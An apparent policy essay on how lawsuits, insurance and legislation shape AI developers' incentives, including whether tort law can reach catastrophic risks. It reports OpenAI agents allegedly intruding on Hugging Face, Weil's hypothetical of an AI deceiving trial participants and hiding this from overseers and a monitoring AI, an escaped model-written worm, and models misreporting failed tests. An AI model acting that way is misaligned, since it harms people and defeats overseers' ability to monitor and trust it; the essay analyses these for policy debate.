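Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the federal judge relied heavily on the fact that earlier versions of the research had survived, and he ordered Meta to produce them. In two of the four documents, staff had discussed a change they apparently never made. Meta says it deleted no findings. The District of Columbia's appeals court let Williams's order stand in July, but Meta faced a demanding test. It had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

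Meta's supporters regard such advice as ordinary. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed by the Chamber and NetChoice, says lawyers routinely teach staff to write carefully, and cites a guide to avoiding "the Internal Document from Hell". Some of this advice is sensible, since an engineer who writes "this is negligence" may know nothing about the law. But the brief also quotes the Los Angeles court's view that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. A company can therefore lawfully take advice against starting a study. Losing the study may matter more than the editing of a slide, because discovery cannot recover research that nobody did.

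In September 2025 six whistleblowers from Meta made the broader allegation that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. A letter from US senators, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), reports their claim that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to a discussion of dieting or body image. Meta disputes their account. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports the allegation that lawyers began screening studies after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021. If that is true, lawsuits were only part of the cause, and political attention can also discourage research.

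There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer dropping a safety study for fear of lawsuits. The closest is a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on the economy, and that at least two employees had left over it. That report concerns jobs, and Gizmodo's summary of it, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, does not mention liability. In contrast, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning only two months after the Raines sued. Lawsuits could plausibly discourage AI safety research, but this is still a prediction. The effect would also be hard to detect, since a cancelled study leaves little trace.

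Discovery can also discourage outside critics. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI used its litigation with Musk to subpoena Encode, a nonprofit that had supported some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time to serve the subpoena. OpenAI wanted evidence that Musk was involved in founding Encode, and Calvin said there was none. A company may legitimately ask whether a rival is behind a critic, but a nonprofit with a few staff may avoid the next dispute if responding to a subpoena is expensive.

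### Getting the information without punishing research

One proposed remedy is to stop plaintiffs from using a company's own safety research against it, but the earlier example shows why this may not be enough.

| Rule | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher damages if the developer knew | $20 million | $31 million | Skip the study |
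| Plaintiffs can't use the study | $20 million | $21 million | Skip the study |
| Higher damages if it knew or should have checked | $60 million | $31 million | Do the study and fix any problem |

Protecting the study removes the penalty for learning about a danger, but also the penalty for ignoring it, so the developer would leave the problem alone and pay the $40 million. Making the developer pay as much for failing to check works better here. Negligence law already does this to some extent, since liability can depend on what a careful company should have known. However, a jury then has to decide which studies a careful developer would have done. Real developers also have other reasons to do research, such as keeping users and staff.

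A narrower protection could still help. In American aviation, plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a damages suit, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer's frank analysis if the developer gave the data to a regulator and acted on the findings.

Limits on secret settlements would address a different problem, because they affect only evidence that already exists. Florida has restricted court orders and agreements that conceal public hazards since 1990. A wider rule could let Keller keep the amount private while her lawyers published the engineer's warning. It might also reduce what injured people receive, because a developer would no longer pay for silence. That trade-off seems fair when the product is still in use, although the victim would bear the loss.

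Mandatory incident reports don't depend on anyone suing, so they could cover a near miss like the one at the water utility. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. A duty to report also works only if the developer notices the incident. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI allegedly didn't notice during that time.

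Employees may know about a danger that no monitoring system or subpoena has revealed. In 2024 current and former staff of AI companies wrote an open letter asking for more protection when they speak out about risks. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* explains that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the staff were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe, but only if their job involves managing such risks. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on the older laws.

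## How insurance and legislation limit or extend what developers pay

Even a large verdict changes a product only if someone who controls it expects to bear the cost. Suppose a jury orders a developer to pay $100 million for injuries like Ruth Keller's. The managers who decide how to test the chatbot lose nothing if an insurer pays the full amount and renews the policy at the same price, and they lose very little if a statute caps the award at $1 million.

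Inside a company, the people in control can also be different from those who bear the cost of damages. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes two special classes of stock. One lets a trust with "financially disinterested" trustees elect most of the directors. The other gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither class has economic rights, so the cost of a damages award would fall on ordinary shareholders, who can't outvote the people in charge. The founders presumably own ordinary shares too, so they would also lose money from a large award.

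Florida's suit against OpenAI names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (The Next Web, *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general*, 2026). But companies usually promise to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance to do so, so Altman might never pay anything himself.

### How an insurer can regulate

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless developers more, refuse to cover them, or make safeguards a condition of the policy. Fire insurers tried to prevent losses in the 1890s by helping found Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products.

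Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing $500 million in claims, and an insurer covers it for $12 million. Extra testing would cost $3 million and halve the chance, saving the insurer $5 million a year on average. If the insurer takes $5 million off the premium of developers that test, the developer gains $2 million by testing. If the insurer can't tell who tests and charges everyone $12 million, the developer saves $3 million by skipping the extra testing. Insurance then makes the product more dangerous, because an uninsured developer would have tested to protect itself.

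The effect of insurance therefore depends on whether insurers can recognise a safe system. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers regulate their customers much less than other scholars had claimed, partly because gathering the necessary information is expensive. AI makes this harder. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company benefits if insurers believe this, but the claim is plausible because a strong password, for example, does not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

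Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. This is the closest thing yet to an AI insurer acting as a regulator, but it would supervise the businesses that use agents, not the developers that train them. It would put pressure on a developer only if insurers charged more for agents built on that developer's models and customers switched.

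### Why many insurers exclude AI instead

Most of the movement so far has been toward less coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as still preparing to use such exclusions. By November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

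Insurers are wary of AI risks partly because one failure can affect many customers at once. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and the losses are independent, their insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely much more. If all 10,000 rely on one model and lose money only when it fails, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate how likely a failure is, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

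Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this silence could leave claims in dispute. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the scope of new AI exclusions too. For instance, if a company's staff use a chatbot to draft a misleading advertisement, it may be unclear whether the resulting claim arose from AI or from the people who approved the advertisement.

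An insurance exclusion leaves the developer liable, but the insurer won't pay the claim. This strengthens deterrence for a rich developer, which has to pay claims itself, but mostly protects a small one from being sued, because there is little money to collect. In the hypothetical case of the uninsured start-up with $2 million in the bank, a $20 million policy would have been worth far more to the plaintiff's lawyers than anything else the company owned. Exclusions therefore push plaintiff firms even further towards the largest developers.

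Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government should help build an AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up adoption. The best-known American precedent is nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has required reactor owners to carry insurance and has limited what they can owe for an accident, now to about $16 billion across the industry. This guarantees some money for victims, but it also means that nobody in the industry expects to pay for damage above the limit.

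### What the developers have told investors

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower (Dey, *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits, FT reports*). Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. An executive at Aon, the broker OpenAI had used, said insurers did not have "enough capacity" to cover companies that provide models.

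OpenAI had therefore considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for possible settlements. A captive can spread a loss over several years, but the developer still bears the loss, so it still has an incentive to avoid claims. Investors also bear some of the cost, though most of them have no say over how the models work.

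About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's share-offering document describe risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company also doubts that its current policies would be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

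According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement, that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive, and that it had given indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. When a developer indemnifies a business customer, the cost of a lawsuit moves back to the developer, where deterrence works best because the developer can change the model.

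Anthropic also warns investors that copyright law on training is unsettled (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Such warnings are weak evidence of how much a company fears a suit, because shareholders could sue the company for omitting them. A reserve, money set against an expected loss, would be better evidence. American accounting rules require one only when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Few untested injury claims meet that standard, and a company has a strong reason not to show plaintiffs' lawyers what it expects to pay.

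In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and he puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of that revenue. Anthropic can evidently pay for ordinary lawsuits without insurance, although it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June. The Next Web pointed out that the company would have to disclose the investigation by 42 attorneys general. In October, Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 29 copyright suits against OpenAI, on top of the injury and state cases. It argues that any lawyer would consider how a bankruptcy might play out. But a company that can still pay cannot easily use bankruptcy to escape claims. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to settle its talc claims through a subsidiary's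 bankruptcy, and courts rejected every attempt.

### Laws that widen or narrow the right to sue

Legislators can change what developers pay more directly, by deciding who may sue and for how much.

| Law or bill | Main effect on liability | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Safety duties for companion chatbots, with at least $1,000 per violation | Injured people | In force since January 2026 |
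| California AB 316 | Defendants can't argue that the AI acted autonomously | Applies in any civil suit | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Treats AI systems as products | Injured people, states and the US attorney general | Introduced in September 2025, no sign of a vote |
| California SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million over safety plans and incident reports | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
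| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Shields developers when professionals use their AI | None, since it is a defence | Introduced in June 2025, no sign of a vote |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Limits what states can require of developers | Not a new right to sue | Pending, with a rewrite under way |

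SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, offers plaintiff firms the statutory damages that most chatbot injury suits lack, plus lawyers' fees. But the user must have suffered some injury from the violation, and the law covers only chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, although Altman's promise of a version that could act like a friend would weaken that argument.

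California's AB 316 is less well known but could matter more for agents. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and disrupted treatment, the law would bar its developer from arguing in its defense that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that something else had caused the injury.

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether a chatbot is a product and make it harder for developers to escape liability through their terms of service. Its sponsors, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, argue that companies test products more carefully when they have to pay for injuries. The RISE Act, sponsored by Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers that publish how their models work from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses a model and a client is harmed. Lummis argues that trained professionals should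 remain responsible for the tools they choose. Under the RISE Act, Keller could still have sued the developer, because she asked the chatbot herself. If her doctor had asked it and passed on the answer, she might have been able to sue only the doctor. Both bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, and new sponsors would have to revive them because Durbin and Lummis are retiring.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state laws that most directly address the risks of the most powerful models, leave enforcement of their safety rules to the state attorney general. Colorado's 2024 AI Act did the same. This avoids thousands of suits over paperwork, but it makes enforcement in each state depend on one elected official with a limited staff. A plaintiffs' firm can't collect anything for a missing incident report, though it may be able to use the omission as evidence of carelessness in an injury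 case.

No American law appears to cap damages for AI developers in particular, but many states already limit punitive damages in injury suits generally. A cap can make a case not worth bringing. With a $1 million cap on damages in the hypothetical death case, the firm's expected fee would have fallen from $2.1 million to $105,000 before any discount for delay, which is a fourteenth of the cost of bringing the suit.

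An Illinois bill would have gone much further, protecting developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the events in which a careless developer could do the most damage. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It does not appear to have become law.

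### Federal override of state law

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws.

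In Colorado, legal pressure from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department worked before any court had ruled. Both challenged the state's AI Act, and in May the governor signed a weaker replacement. Developers and their allies can evidently use the threat of a lawsuit as effectively as plaintiff firms can.

A statute would be harder to resist. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

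Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone general laws, protections for minors, and rules for businesses that use AI. Keller's negligence claim and the states' deception suits should therefore survive. In November Trahan proposed going further and letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does.

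Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks Democratic control of both chambers from January could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states. President Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict, so any federal law that overrides state laws will probably have to satisfy both him and the Democrats in Congress.

### Who wants which rule

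Developers and their investors mostly ask for one national standard, arguing that conflicting state rules would slow useful products and hurt small companies most. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who agree. The argument is a good one against fifty different testing regimes, but it is weaker against ordinary injury law, which already varies between states for cars, drugs and other products.

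Developers do not all want the same rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards, and in November it delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). A company that already does expensive safety work gains if its rivals have to do it too, but that does not make the checks a bad idea.

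The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, opposes immunity for AI companies. It says that injured people need a remedy and that liability makes companies careful. Its members would also lose fees if Congress barred these claims. Consumer groups and unions, which have no fees at stake, also opposed the June draft. An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

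Insurers have mostly pressed regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought it, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. The insurers argue that they can't responsibly sell cover for losses they can't estimate. Wider liability would make existing policies more expensive to honour but would also bring in customers for new ones.

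The administration only partly sides with developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to tax litigation funders, but he also said in September that there would be "no liability shield" for AI safety risks. Taxing the investors who pay for suits without shielding developers would leave developers legally responsible but make it harder for some victims to prove that responsibility.

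## Whether lawsuits reach the harms that matter most for AI safety

A developer could pay full compensation for every ordinary injury it causes and still take too little care to prevent the worst harms its models might cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that two of the most severe risks are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and that AI systems could escape human control. He adds that nobody understands either risk well yet. The claim that lawsuits reduce the harms that matter is weakest if they don't reduce these two risks.

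### The suits so far

By 10 March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 90 American copyright suits against AI companies, including some that plaintiffs later dropped. Injury suits started later, but their number has grown quickly. In November 2025, the site listed 13 product liability suits against all developers. Eleven months later, OpenAI alone faced about 80 injury and state suits. The table combines these totals with court filings and press reports, so the dates differ and some rows overlap.

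| Subject | Suits | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, all AI companies | 90 | 10 March 2026 |
| Defamation, all AI companies | 6 | 7 November 2025 |
| Injury and state suits against OpenAI | About 80 | 15 October 2026 |
| Suicide, delusions and similar harm, coordinated in California | 33 | 1 December 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, in US courts | 37 | September 2026 |
| State suits against OpenAI | At least 11 | December 2026 |
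| Dangers of developing advanced models, as the main subject | 2 | December 2026 |
| Help with a biological weapon | None known | December 2026 |

California and the four nonprofits in San Francisco brought the two suits about advanced models. Privacy suits are harder to count because a complaint about recorded calls may or may not qualify as a suit over AI.

Since 37 of the suits come from one shooting, the counts are a better guide to what lawyers think they can win than to how often a harm occurs. Edelson PC (2026) advertises that it filed the first lawsuit in "every major category of AI harm", but its list of categories omits biological weapons and loss of control.

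### Seven harms compared

A suit is most likely to change a developer's conduct when someone can sue, prove what caused the harm and measure the damages, when the developer can pay, and when the harm happens early enough for the suit to prevent something worse.

| Harm | Victim | Provable cause | Measurable damages | Defendant able to pay | Early enough to teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes | Yes, from download records | Yes, by statute | Yes | Yes |
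| Privacy | Yes | Usually | Mainly where a statute sets them | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Disputed, though transcripts help | Yes | Large developers | Yes |
| Violence by users | Yes | Harder, because someone else attacked | Yes | Large developers, for most attacks | Yes |
| Intrusion by agents | Yes | Often, from computer logs | Often small | Usually | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons | Only after an attack | Doubtful | Enormous | No | Perhaps not |
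| Loss of control | Only after an injury | Varies | From nothing to enormous | Not for a catastrophe | Only if small failures come first |

Intrusions by AI agents are the best early evidence of loss of control, but their victims may have little to sue for. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it. The company spends heavily to investigate and protect itself, yet injury law gives it no claim for that money. The federal computer crime statute might apply if a court treated the model as an agent capable of breaking the law. He also suggests that courts could borrow from that statute to create a new duty for developers.

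The first difficulty in suing over a biological weapon is showing that an AI model was involved. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank password a criminal steals may never learn that AI helped. Investigators of an outbreak could face the same problem, especially if the attacker also used textbooks and several models. A developer might then argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. That argument would sound odd from a company that had publicly warned of such attacks, but some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse of their guns was foreseeable.

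The law can still apply to some severe harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a computer worm that a model writes during a company's own tests and that escapes and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable under existing law if it had been careless. The larger problem is timing, because a developer has time after a suicide or a shooting to prevent the next one, but the first successful pandemic weapon could kill millions of people before anyone files a complaint.

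### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawsuits would not fully deter a developer from risking a harm it could not pay for, even if plaintiffs could always prove their case. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is the most he can lose.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer has $100 billion, and it could halve the risk by buying a safeguard that costs $300 million a year.

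| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Average loss per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | $200 million gain | $250 million loss |

A company with $100 billion to lose that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard, because the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had $600 billion at stake. Shareholders can lose the value of their stock as well as the company's cash, so a very valuable developer has more reason to be careful than its cash alone would give it. But making the disaster ten times worse would not increase the company's incentive, because it would still have only the same $100 billion to lose.

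Shavell shows that the same gap can lead a company to do something it should not do at all. If the developer's model earned $400 million a year and brought no other benefits, society would lose $600 million a year on average. The company would subtract only $100 million from its earnings and go ahead.

A negligence rule reduces the problem because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the safeguard cost $80 million and a court would consider it sufficient. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm it causes no matter how careful it was, the safeguard would still save only $50 million. Under negligence, it would save the full $100 million, so the company would buy it. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the company would not buy it under either rule.

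Ramakrishnan adds that a company may become more reckless after its first disaster. A company that expects the resulting lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose from another accident, and it may race to build something profitable enough to save itself.

Real executives also care about their reputations and their lives. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, agrees that destroying the world would be bad for the developer too, but argues that the developer would not treat the loss of eight billion other people as its own.

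Smaller companies can run out of money long before a catastrophe. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company mainly blamed the cost of developing its product, but a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cites "potential litigation related liabilities". Anyone it still owes for an injury will probably have to compete with its other creditors.

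### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe occurs. When a system causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but could easily have caused far worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the disaster that was avoided.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 in damages to each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

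This could correct the incentives of the company with $100 billion, which ignores $900 million of the $1 billion yearly risk. If it had a 1 in 10 chance each year of a smaller accident of this kind, punitive damages of $9 billion per accident would add the missing $900 million to its expected yearly costs. A safeguard that halved the chance of both kinds of accident would then save it $500 million a year, so it would pay the $300 million for the safeguard. But if the yearly chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 200, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the company has.

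The proposal would also change which cases plaintiff firms want. At a 35% fee, the drug trial would be worth about $700 million to the lawyers instead of $3.5 million. Firms would have equally strong reasons to look for evidence of catastrophic risk and to exaggerate it. They still could not do much with the near miss at the water utility, because courts can award punitive damages only alongside an ordinary claim.

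Weil accepts that estimating the risk is hard. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.002% instead of 0.2% would award $20 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. But he argues that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, after seeing how the system failed. He told AXRP that juries don't have to be precise as long as they aren't consistently biased in one direction. They may be biased if real juries, like Viscusi's mock jurors, are harder on companies that have studied a risk.

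Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant, on due process grounds, to approve awards many times larger than the actual harm. In the drug trial the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil answers that some precedents support high multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. This deals well with the state rules but less well with due process, because states cannot override a constitutional limit.

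Fathom, an AI policy group, doubts that non-expert judges and juries should set the standard of care years after the event, when the field will have changed completely. Weil says juries can rely on expert witnesses, as they do in other technical cases. Ramakrishnan worries that plaintiffs may struggle to find any. Many outside experts used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their permission to study the models.

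Weil worries most that warnings may not come. Developers could also learn to prevent only the accidents that trigger punitive damages. In the example of the $100 billion company, a filter that halved the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of disaster would save the company $450 million a year. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would tie the award closely to how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. This makes sense in principle, but the jury would have to estimate a second number that nobody knows how to measure.

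### Strict liability, insurance or approval in advance

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability. He thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence because they would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done. It also rewards companies for finding new precautions, while negligence law mainly requires established ones.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because models can help people who pay the developer nothing. A freely available model that finds software flaws may help some attackers but many more defenders. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for those the model prevented. Weil would rather subsidise such benefits directly. To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury just by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned,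 for example by encouraging a suicide.

Compulsory insurance would bring in an insurer with its own money at risk. Under Weil's version, the required coverage would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not release the model unless an insurer or the developer's investors agreed to provide the money. But he told the AXRP podcast that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, the figure American regulators use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

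Shavell also warned in 1986 that compulsory insurance can backfire when insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. An alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, but in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) he notes that this can shut out companies whose activities would be worthwhile.

An agency that approves models before release could require the $300 million safeguard however little money the developer had.

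| Rule | Would the company buy the $300 million safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | No, it saves $50 million |
| Negligence | No, it saves at most $100 million |
| Strict liability with $10 billion of insurance | No, it saves about $55 million |
| Strict liability with Weil's punitive damages | Yes, if smaller accidents are common enough |
| Approval in advance | Yes, if the agency knows to require it |

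Weil doubts that a regulatory agency would know enough, because developers understand their systems better than officials do, and he thinks no set of rules could guarantee that a very capable model is safe. He also fears that judges could read new regulations as replacing liability, so he wants any such law to preserve liability explicitly. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they would keep lawsuits to fill the gaps and to punish companies that break the rules.

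Advance approval seems the better main tool for catastrophic harm. The company in the example has a tenth of the incentive it should have, so an agency could get a good deal wrong and still improve on that. The agency also would not need to know the right safeguard in advance. Ramakrishnan wants the law to make developers investigate their own risks, with officials or independent experts checking that they do so properly. However, a cautious agency could delay models that would have saved lives, and the people who would have benefited might never know.

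Ramakrishnan also suggests ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. For example, they could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired credible outside investigators. A director's savings would not compensate the victims of a pandemic, but the fear of losing those savings might lead directors to hire investigators. He still doubts that such measures would be enough without regulation in advance.

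### How suits over ordinary harms could still help

Some precautions work against several dangers at once. The Raines' complaint and many later ones allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. A developer that tests for longer because it fears this accusation may also find other problems. Different dangers could also share a cause, such as flattery. It is plausible but unproven that the same kind of training teaches models to please users by supporting their delusions and to assure developers that failed tests went well.

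The suits over violence probably have the closest link to severe misuse, because some of them concern what OpenAI did after its systems flagged a dangerous user. If such cases lead developers to hire better reviewers and contact the police sooner, the same people and procedures could catch someone who wants help with a pathogen. A ruling that developers must protect strangers from a dangerous user would also apply when the user planned a much larger attack.

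The states' claims over AI agents directly address loss of control. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, according to Bernard and Hendrix. If a court treated that as deception, other developers would have to take their safety promises more seriously, but they might also make fewer of them.

These benefits depend on how developers respond. A suicide-hotline notice does nothing about weapons, while a larger team for reviewing dangerous accounts might do a lot. The public record contains more changes like the hotline notice, although developers rarely disclose how they staff their safety teams.

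### How they could make severe risks worse

A developer's safety staff have limited time, so lawsuits over one harm could draw work away from another. Suppose an extra $1 million spent on protecting teenagers saves $3 million in expected damages, while the same sum spent on testing for biological weapons risks saves almost nothing because no one has sued over such a weapon. A company trying to cut its legal costs would move money from weapons testing to protecting teenagers, or it could enlarge its whole safety budget. There seems to be no public data showing which has happened.

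Lawsuits can also penalise openness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish liability after a harm. A developer that publishes its failures is therefore easier to sue than an equally careless one that doesn't. The states' October complaints already rely on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and other companies will have noticed. Ramakrishnan considers this penalty on openness especially worrying for advanced AI, because the public depends on developers to discover and explain the risks. One remedy he proposes is extra damages against a developer that harms someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.

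Fear of liability may also discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Fewer releases would make some attacks harder, but would take useful tools away from defenders and independent safety researchers. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the model.

The loss of information seems more dangerous than the diversion of money, because a rich developer can hire more staff, but outsiders cannot easily replace a warning the company decided not to publish.

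### Internal models and open-weight models

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Product liability law fits unreleased models poorly because nobody has bought or received a product. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law still covers them, so the owners of the machines damaged by the escaped worm could sue.

That helps only after something has escaped. Before then, a state might learn of the danger through a subpoena or from an employee, but it could subpoena only a company it already had reason to suspect. For these models, a duty to report tests and incidents to a regulator would help much more than a right to sue.

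Lawsuits would also be much less effective if a government took over a leading developer. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) explains that governments are often immune from suits and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

People harmed by an open-weight model may know exactly what happened and still find nobody who can pay. The developer may be abroad with no assets in the United States, and it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Courts also usually decline to impose strict liability for a dangerous object once it has left its maker's control.

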